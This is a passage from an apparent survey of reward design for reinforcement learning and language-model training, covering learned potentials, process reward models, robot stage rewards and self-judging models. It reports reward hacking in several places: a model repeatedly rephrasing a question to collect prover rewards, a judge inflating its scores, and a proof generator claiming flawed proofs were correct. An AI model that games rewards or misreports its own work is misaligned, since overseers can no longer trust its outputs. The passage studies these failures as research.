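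In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Viewers can't reliably judge this force from video, so replacing the benchmark's program with a vision-language model would not have solved the problem. The model's ratings were also least accurate for the best agents, differing from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

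Human comments can correct visible faults. Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting agent was slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its steadier gait. *EvoNav* (2026), which addresses robot navigation, gives the language model several measurements of each candidate reward function instead of a single score.

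### Preferences as rewards and as potentials

A language model can also shape a reward without writing code for it. In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of short text descriptions from the game NetHack and pick the more promising one. A smaller network trained on these choices gave the agent an intrinsic reward while it played. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher than agents trained on the game's score. *MaestroMotif* (2024) extends the method to skills. A person describes each skill in words, the model's preferences provide a separate reward for it, and the model writes code that starts, stops and combines the skills.

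In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out that such intrinsic rewards can change which policy is best. Someone also has to translate the agent's situation into text. Their method avoids both problems by having a vision-language model compare images and turning its preferences into a potential.

The model sees two images from the agent's experience and picks the one closer to the goal. A network then learns a score $r_\psi$ for each image, so that the probability of preferring image $i$ to image $j$ is

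$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_\psi(i)}}{e^{r_\psi(i)} + e^{r_\psi(j)}}$$

The potential of a state is $\Phi = 0.9\,\sigma(r_\psi)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and it is zero at the end of an episode. If two images have scores of 1 and 0, the model should choose the first 73% of the time. The images' potentials are 0.66 and 0.45, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from the second state to the first earns a shaping reward of about 0.20. The factor of 0.9 keeps the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive.

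Because errors in the potential do not change the best policy, Müller and Kudenko could use small models that run on a single GPU. On the four robot-arm tasks, one model chose correctly 48% to 59% of the time, while always choosing the same position would have been correct 49.5% of the time. It had a strong bias towards the second image. On three kitchen tasks, a different model chose correctly 60% to 75% of the time.

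Even so, agents with the potential learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward. On the button-pressing task, an agent whose potential came from a model that was right 59% of the time reached the best policy sooner than an agent with a hand-made dense reward. On the two tasks where the model did no better than chance, the potential helped only slightly. Adding the learned score directly as a reward helped on some tasks but led to poor policies on others.

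The researchers then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could control. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. When every label was wrong, agents at first performed worse than agents trained without shaping, but they still learned the task.

### Does a generated reward suit only one agent?

Booth and colleagues found that experts can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. An automated search could easily do the same, because it scores every candidate using the same algorithm. Eureka may make this more likely, since its feedback to the language model includes how well that algorithm is optimizing each reward component.

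*Eureka*, *Text2Reward* and *A Bird's-Eye View* do not test for this problem in their main comparisons, because they train the final agents with the same algorithm they use in the search. When Ma and colleagues tried a different simulator, they ran a new search there. ERA-S and ERA-U worked on new tasks and with other learning algorithms, but they wrote new rewards for each task. These results show that a search procedure can transfer, not that a finished reward can.

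Some methods start each new agent from the best policy found so far, which makes overfitting harder to detect. A reward chosen this way may improve a partly trained agent but fail to train one from scratch.

In Eureka's pen-spinning experiment, a reward written for one set of goals also worked for another, but only when the agent already had the basic skill. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning a pen to random angles with a simulated hand. After training on that task, the agent used the same reward to learn a sequence of angles that made the pen spin, and it completed many spins in a row. An agent that trained on the sequence from the start, with the same reward, could not complete a single spin.

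The tests on real robots also evaluated trained policies. Xie and colleagues trained agents in simulation, then used them to pick up and stack cubes with a real Franka arm after minor calibration. DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, also has the language model write settings that vary the simulated physics during training, so that the policy can work on a real robot. These methods still produce a trained network, as the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) notes, and the robot does not need the reward code after training.

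A direct test would train several different algorithms with a finished reward. Zheng and colleagues did this with their learned reward when they switched from an actor-critic method to Q-learning. The test would require only a few training runs, far fewer than the search for the reward. Because the reward is code, a person could also read and edit it for a new agent.

Rewards can also fail in new environments. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) warn in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers choose rewards with particular situations in mind, and that the same reward may lead to bad behaviour in others, such as unfamiliar terrain. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and have the agent act cautiously where that evidence is unclear. A reward found by a search that uses only one simulator may also lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

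### From rewards to learning rules

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, adapted REvolve to write an agent's update rule as code, instead of its reward function. People can read the resulting rule, unlike DiscoRL's, which is a neural network learned by meta-gradient.

To encourage new ideas, the researchers banned several standard methods, including using one value estimate to update another, as Q-learning does. Small edits to early rules rarely helped and often made training unstable, so they had the language model rewrite a whole component of its code at a time or combine two different rules. The outer score is the agent's average performance on five tasks, including Mountain Car and Acrobot.

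Each rule needs 25 training runs, five on each task. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a search of ten generations took about 12 days. The best rules from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69, and those from Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.37 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is the upper reference score for the tasks. The researchers then had a language model suggest ranges for each rule's numerical settings and tested random values within them. They report that after this tuning the new rules were competitive with standard algorithms, including PPO and DQN, on several benchmarks.

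## Rewards for each step or stage in language models and robots, 2022 to 2026

A language model that solves mathematics problems faces much the same difficulty as the agent in DoorKey. It chooses one token at a time, and a program checks only the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with solutions of up to 65,536 tokens, so a single number could be the feedback on tens of thousands of choices. Training makes all ten steps of a solution less likely when only the tenth is wrong, and it makes two mistakes more likely when they cancel out and the answer is right.

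Some researchers reward only the result and make up for the weak signal with a huge number of attempts. Others train a *process reward model*, which scores every step, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution. Robot designers face the same choice when a robot has to open a cupboard, pick up a cup and put it inside before it receives any reward.

### Labels for each step

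*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that rewarding final answers produced more correct answers with relatively little labeling. Reducing mistakes in the reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a close approximation of that feedback.

That study used grade-school problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used competition problems from the MATH dataset. They paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To target the current reward model's mistakes, they mostly chose solutions that it scored highly but that had the wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

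The finished reward model, built on GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.17. Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each of 500 test problems and kept the one with the highest score, which was right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

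The two reward models were trained on different data, but step labels also did clearly better in a smaller test on identical solutions. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not as rewards to train the model that wrote them.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human markers with repeated attempts to finish a solution. A language model writes eight different endings from each step, and a program checks the answers. If three of the eight are right, the step's "soft" label is 3/8, and its "hard" label is 1 because at least one ending was right. These labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct.

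The researchers trained a process reward model on the hard labels, then used its scores as rewards in PPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems.

| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
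| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards added 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, but the labels took a lot of computation. Labeling a solution with ten steps requires generating 80 extra endings. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate that this approach takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. They add that both kinds of label are inaccurate. The hard label is too high for a step that leads to the right answer only by luck, and the soft label is too low for good steps in problems that the model usually gets wrong.

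### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that earlier step rewards measured the wrong thing. They propose rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $s$ is the solution so far, $a$ is the next step, and $\mu$ is the model that would write the rest. $V^\mu(s)$ is the chance of success before the step, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the chance after it.

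Suppose the chance is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after one step and 0.4 after two. A reward equal to the chance itself would give the steps 0.5 and 0.4, so the second would look almost as good as the first even though it lowered the chance. The progress rewards are $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$.

These are the shaping rewards with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. After the last step, the chance is either 1 or 0. If the third step completes a correct solution, it earns 0.6 and the total is 0.8. If it gives a wrong answer, it earns $-0.4$ and the total is $-0.2$. The total is always the final result minus the starting chance of 0.2, so the model cannot raise the total by adding unnecessary steps.

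Setlur and colleagues depart from ordinary shaping in how they assign credit. An ordinary policy gradient credits each step with all the rewards that follow, and potential-based shaping then has no effect on average, as Gupta, Chandak and colleagues pointed out. Here the potential ends at the final result instead of 0, so training would proceed as if the outcome reward were simply larger. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own progress alone, and add this to its expected outcome under the current policy $\pi$:

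$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward. With this reward, a good step can earn credit even in a solution that fails, but the potential-based theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

The model that measures progress, called the prover, has to be different from the one in training, because otherwise progress rewards add nothing to what the policy gradient already calculates from outcomes. A very strong prover is no use either, because it can recover from almost any step. If the prover makes $K$ attempts and succeeds when any of them is right, a chance of $p$ becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. With $K=4$, chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.59, 0.94 and 0.87, so the progress rewards for the two steps are 0.35 and $-0.07$. With $K=32$, all three chances are above 0.999 and the rewards are almost zero.

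A moderately strong prover helps most on hard problems. If a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.02 to 0.05, the reward is 0.03 with a prover that makes one attempt and 0.11 with a prover that makes four.

Setlur and colleagues also tried using a strong prover's chance of success directly as the reward. The trained model learned to rephrase the question over and over, since the prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing.

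In tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards led to accuracy over 7% higher than the outcome reward alone, and the models reached a given accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. This count excludes the attempts needed to train the process reward model. The smaller model was the best prover for both sizes, so the method does more than imitate a stronger model.

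Progress rewards also reduced the loss of variety that had led other researchers to try novelty bonuses. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the model trained with outcome rewards solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The model trained with progress rewards solved more problems than the outcome-trained model at every number of attempts up to 128.

### Step rewards without step labels

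Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step rewards from an ordinary outcome reward model. They use a language model $\pi_\phi$ as the reward model, and score a solution $y$ by comparing its probability under $\pi_\phi$ with its probability under a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training raises this score for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits the score into one reward per token:

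$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a token earns 0.035 if its probability under the reward model is twice its probability under the reference model, and $-0.035$ if it is half.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards is a kind of average of the scores of all possible endings. It lies between their ordinary average and their maximum, which correspond to the soft and hard labels. The reward for a step is therefore again a change in expected success, but nobody has to label the step or generate extra endings. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* to the training data did not improve results further.

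Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used this method, which they call PRIME, to train a language model. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The reward model trains on these solutions, with only "right" or "wrong" as labels.
3. The reward model assigns a reward to every token.
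4. The model trains on both the token rewards and the final results.

PRIME's reward model starts as a copy of the model in training and keeps learning from that model's latest solutions. Cui and colleagues found these updates essential, because a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the solutions change. On a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME needed 2.5 times less experience than training on outcomes alone and scored 6.9% higher on hard mathematics problems.

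### The case for rewarding only the result

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the strongest evidence against step rewards. DeepSeek's researchers trained a large pretrained model with two rewards, one for the correct answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work, notice mistakes and try other approaches, although it wasn't directly rewarded for any of these behaviors. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential".

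DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project, and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
- The model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

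Rewarding correct steps could also discourage useful mistakes. A model that tries an approach, finds that it fails and turns back has written some wrong steps, but it has also ruled out that approach. Cui and colleagues concede this point. DeepSeek's researchers suggest that human ideas of good reasoning may even stop a model from finding better methods.

Outcome rewards worked partly because the model could already solve some problems. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each question. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 16 is right, which gives training a correct solution to reinforce. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 15%. DeepSeek also tried two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on the AIME.

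DeepSeek also encountered reward hacking directly. For questions without a checkable answer, the researchers used a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to hacking. That model scored final answers rather than reasoning steps, so this is evidence against learned rewards in general, not just process rewards. The researchers say their failures do not prove that process reward models cannot work. They found these models useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

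### Replies and longer tasks

PRIME addresses the expense of labels and makes it cheaper to keep the reward model up to date. Other researchers have tried to make reward hacking harder. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE, which changes how step rewards are combined. Suppose a process reward model scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.8. Adding two easy steps that score 0.9 each would raise the total to 4.6 without fixing the bad step. PURE instead uses the lowest score, 0.2, as the return for every step up to and including the worst one, and gives nothing for later steps, including the two added ones.

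More reliable step labels would also help. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a reward model that scores proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using any learned model to judge steps brings back the reward hacking that checkable answers had removed. It proposes checking the steps with fixed programs too, which works only for tasks whose steps a program can check.

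*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a process reward model by how the models trained with it behave. This standard is sensible because a reward model can rank ordinary solutions well and still give high scores to the strange ones that training produces.

Intermediate rewards matter more for agents that act over many turns, such as a program that searches the web, reads several pages and then answers. Each action is a natural step, so DeepSeek's first objection is weaker here. But judging an action is harder than judging a line of algebra, because a reasonable search may find nothing. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers have to estimate the quality of a single action from the eventual outcome.

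*PRO-Step* (2026) measured how uncertain such judgements are by comparing a language model's labels for the steps of a document-search agent with a stronger model's labels. Agreement, given as κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, so the labels may still be useful overall, but they are weak evidence of how well the agent reasons.

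*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) learns its rewards from complete attempts. In each round, the current agent attempts the tasks, a process reward model trains on the results, and the agent trains on the new rewards. The agent stays close to its previous policy because a larger change would lead it into situations that the reward model had never trained on.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea behind PRIME to whole actions. PRIME requires every attempt to be either right or wrong. This method learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, so it can use graded results, such as a partly completed order in an online shop.

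Researchers still disagreed about learned step rewards in the second half of 2026. The two sides have not tested models of similar size: the clearest gains come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's model had 671 billion. Step rewards are most promising when a model rarely succeeds on its own, and least necessary when it succeeds often enough to learn from the results.

### Stages in robot tasks

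A robot designer can often detect when a stage ends, such as when the robot grasps a cup. A reward machine can reward the robot at that moment, but gives no guidance on the way there. Tongzhou Mu, Minghua Liu and Hao Su (2024) developed DrS ("dense reward learning from stages"), which learns a reward that provides this guidance. For each stage, they trained a classifier to distinguish attempts that got past it from attempts that got stuck. The reward at each moment is the number of the current stage, plus or minus up to a third of a point depending on the classifier's output.

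In stage 1 the robot therefore receives between 0.67 and 1.33 per step, and in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33, so a later stage always gives a higher reward. Mu and colleagues tested DrS on more than 1,000 variants of three kinds of task: picking and placing objects, turning taps and opening cabinet doors. The learned rewards could train new agents on objects that were not in the original training, and on some tasks they worked as well as hand-made rewards.

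The robot receives this reward for being in a stage, not for making progress. If the episode ended on success with a final reward of 3, a robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ could instead collect a discounted total of about 200 by staying in stage 2 forever. Letting the episode continue after success avoids this, because the robot then collects the most reward by reaching the final stage early and staying there.

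Other researchers estimate progress from video. The simplest method labels each frame by its position in the recording, so the halfway point counts as 50% progress. This goes wrong when one person takes much longer than another to smooth out a T-shirt before folding it. SARM, a stage-aware model from 2025, first identifies the current stage and then estimates progress within it. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) addresses recordings that include mistakes and wasted movements. It reports better results than standard methods with both clean and flawed recordings, and its tests on real robots include opening a drawer, putting a peg in a hole and plugging in a charger.

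### Matching successful attempts

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, need neither stages nor video labels. They reward a robot for doing what it did in its own successful attempts and penalize it for doing what it did in failures:

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+_h(s,a)}{w^-_h(s,a)}\right)$$

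The outcome reward $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The terms $w^+_h$ and $w^-_h$ are the shares of successful and failed attempts, respectively, in which the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If 30% of successes and 10% of failures include the action, the logarithm is 1.1. If the percentages are swapped, it is $-1.1$.

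A robot's camera rarely records exactly the same image twice, so a classifier estimates the ratio. If the classifier gives a 75% probability that the action came from a success, the ratio is $0.75/0.25 = 3$.

Tsao and colleagues prove that in an environment without randomness, any policy that is best for this reward is also best for the task. An action that appears in no successful attempt gets the lowest possible bonus. So if the robot is about to leave the path of an earlier success and fail, it would earn at least as much in bonuses by repeating the rest of that success, and would also earn the reward of 1 for finishing. The proof does not cover environments with randomness, where one lucky success could give a reckless action a high bonus.

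In the main tests, the robots started with policies that had already learned from human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then improved them.

| Test | Tasks | With the added reward | With the outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90, simulated kitchens | 16 | Over 80% success | Slower, or lower final success |
| RoboCasa, simulated kitchens | 3 | About 90% success | No improvement |
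| WidowX, a real robot arm | 3 | Over 80% success | No improvement on two tasks |
| π0, a large pretrained robot model, in simulation | 4 | 90% success in about half the steps | 90% success |

The real arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person told the system when the arm had succeeded.

The classifier has to keep training on the robot's new successes. A version whose successes all came from before reinforcement learning did worse in the simulated kitchens. Failures also matter, since learning slowed when the researchers replaced some of the failed attempts in the comparison with successful ones.

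In another test, the robot started with 200 successful demonstrations but no trained policy. The added reward again beat the outcome reward alone but did no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards a robot for resembling the demonstrations and ignores the outcome. Both methods avoid the long wait for a first success because they start with successful demonstrations from people.

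## Judges that are themselves scored, 2024 to 2026

A program can check arithmetic but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks that a program can't check, developers train a language model with a *judge*, another model whose scores serve as the reward. The trained model learns to produce what the judge scores highly, so the judge's mistakes affect its final behaviour. Since 2024, researchers have tried to improve judges during training by giving them a meta-reward for the quality of their judgements.

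### Rewards learned from people's choices

The standard judge is a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model learns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$ for each answer $y$ to a request $x$ by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_+) - r_\phi(x,y_-)\big)$$

where $y_+$ is the preferred answer, $y_-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Developers usually then freeze the reward model and train the language model to get high scores from it.

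A frozen reward model becomes less reliable the more a language model is trained to raise its scores. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one answer in 100. The highest-scoring of 16 random answers then has a 15% chance of being one of these, and the highest-scoring of 256 has a 92% chance. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, and it moves the language model towards kinds of answers that were missing from the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

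*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches in advance for a reward model's errors, both good answers with low scores and bad answers with high ones. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM uses a language model trained to write preferred answers. At each token, it takes the model's most likely continuations and favours the one that lowers the reward. The finished answer should still be good, because it contains only tokens that the language model was likely to write. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on the same preferences with the labels swapped, and steers it towards high rewards.

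The search covers the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, because earlier work found that such pairs influence it most. If the reward model ranks a new answer wrongly against the other answer in the original pair, REFORM adds the corrected pair to the data. The researchers then retrain the reward model.

They tested this on two sets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. When they altered the test answers with padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, the retrained models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones. Accuracy on unaltered answers did not fall.

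REFORM finds its own errors only in a limited sense. The reward model helps find suspicious answers, but the label "good" or "bad" comes from the language model that wrote them, and ultimately from the original human preferences. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check how often these labels were right, and suggested that people could label the new answers instead.

### A model that marks its own answers

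*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the frozen judge with a single model, based on Llama 2 70B, that both wrote answers and scored them. The model first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, the researchers took answers that people had ranked, had a model write a justification and a score for each, and kept the judgements that agreed with the human ranking.

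Each round of training then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. It scored each answer out of 5 against written criteria, three times, and the algorithm averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and training made the best one more likely relative to the worst.

The last step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

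Before the first round, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, in 9.9% of comparisons. This rose to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with people about which of two answers was better 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. It had received no new judging examples, but judging involves following instructions, so general practice may have helped. The original judging examples had raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

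The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it mainly learned to use its existing knowledge better. The average length of its answers grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so length may explain part of the improvement. The researchers did compare answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and their verdicts matched GPT-4's.

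### Scoring the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses the concern that a judge that isn't itself trained will soon stop being useful to an improving model. The researchers gave one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three roles. As the actor, it wrote seven answers to each request. As the judge, it scored every answer 11 times, and the researchers used the average scores to choose answers for training the actor. To stop answers from growing longer, they took the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

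The model acted as a *meta-judge* by comparing its own judgements. For each request, the algorithm picked the answer whose 11 judgements gave the most varied scores. The meta-judge read those judgements two at a time, in both orders, and decided which had applied the criteria more accurately. Each judgement's meta-reward was an Elo rating calculated from these decisions, and DPO trained the judge to prefer the highest-rated judgement to the lowest.

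The table gives results on two benchmarks that used GPT-4 models as referees. The first adjusts for the length of the answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Human-based judging examples only | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Four rounds, actor and judge | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| Four rounds, with the meta-judge | 39.4% | 29.1% |

Most of the improvement came without the third role, the meta-judge. It added about 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and less than 2 on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error was about ±2 points.

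The meta-judge seems to have done more to keep the judge from getting worse than to improve it. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the original model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time. After four rounds, agreement was 53.0% without the meta-judge and 57.4% with it. In a second test, where each judge picked its own best and worst answers, the two methods ended with the same score. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

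The meta-judge also became biased towards higher scores. It picked the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge increasingly picked whichever came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and trained only the actor in the last two.

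### Loops with no outside check

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. If training gives equal weight to this reward and to staying close to the current model, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 1. The first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

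Rewarding a model for the answer it already favours makes it more reliable if that answer is right, and some researchers have found that this kind of reward can beat a trained reward model on reasoning tasks. But the same reward can teach a model to repeat its confident mistakes, a failure that *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies in models that learn reasoning from their own answers.

A model that also writes its own practice questions can produce a higher proportion of invalid ones with each round, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions*. A common filter, which keeps only questions on which the model's answers agree, raised that proportion further. The questions also became disguised repeats of each other. Part of the remedy was to identify repeats using a frozen copy of the original model, which did not change during training.

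In an October 2026 experiment, Ziqian Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on rewards it chose itself with almost no guidance (Zhong, 2026, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*). The 2,400 prompts were mostly questions about the model itself and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the 60 runs, the request for a rating included a statement that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the request included no such statement. The model was rewarded for choosing a valid number, but got nothing extra for choosing a high one.

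Each run lasted 600 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of four prompts, and GRPO reinforced the answers with above-average ratings. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models that behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, others professed bliss or loyalty to the Party, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One praised its own work as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained ones gave identities as different as Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

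A likely explanation is that training amplified chance differences in the early ratings. Before training, the model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 test ratings, and 42 of those were 9s, so the ratings were a poor measure of quality. If one style of answer happened to get a 9 while the others got a 7, GRPO made that style more common. The same network wrote and rated the answers, so training could also change how it rated them.

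Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models said "yes" to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious mean little. The experiment does show that a reward not grounded in anything external can leave the final behaviour largely to chance. The loop that Yuan and colleagues used, by contrast, had written criteria and examples of judging based on human rankings, and it ran for only two rounds, which left it less room to drift.

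### Checking whether an objection is real

Mathematical proofs give a judge firmer ground. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is

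$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that gives it 0.5 gets full marks even if the fault it describes does not exist. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those scores. It checks whether the faults are real and whether they justify the verifier's score. The new reward was

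$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with an invented fault can now earn nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier itself measured this quality, however, so the improvement may partly reflect training to satisfy it.

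The verifier then provided the reward for a proof generator. The generator also had to assess its own proof, because it had tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find a flaw. Its reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ compares the generator's score for itself with the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the written self-assessment. If the layout is right and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1, the rewards are:

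| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and repairing it pays better still.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labelling new proofs by hand became slow. The researchers automated the work by having the verifier analyse each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked the analysis several times, and a majority vote decided whether it was valid. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were judged valid, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a 1. The program discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely,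 and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert opinion.

People graded the final results, so the scores did not depend on the verifier. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

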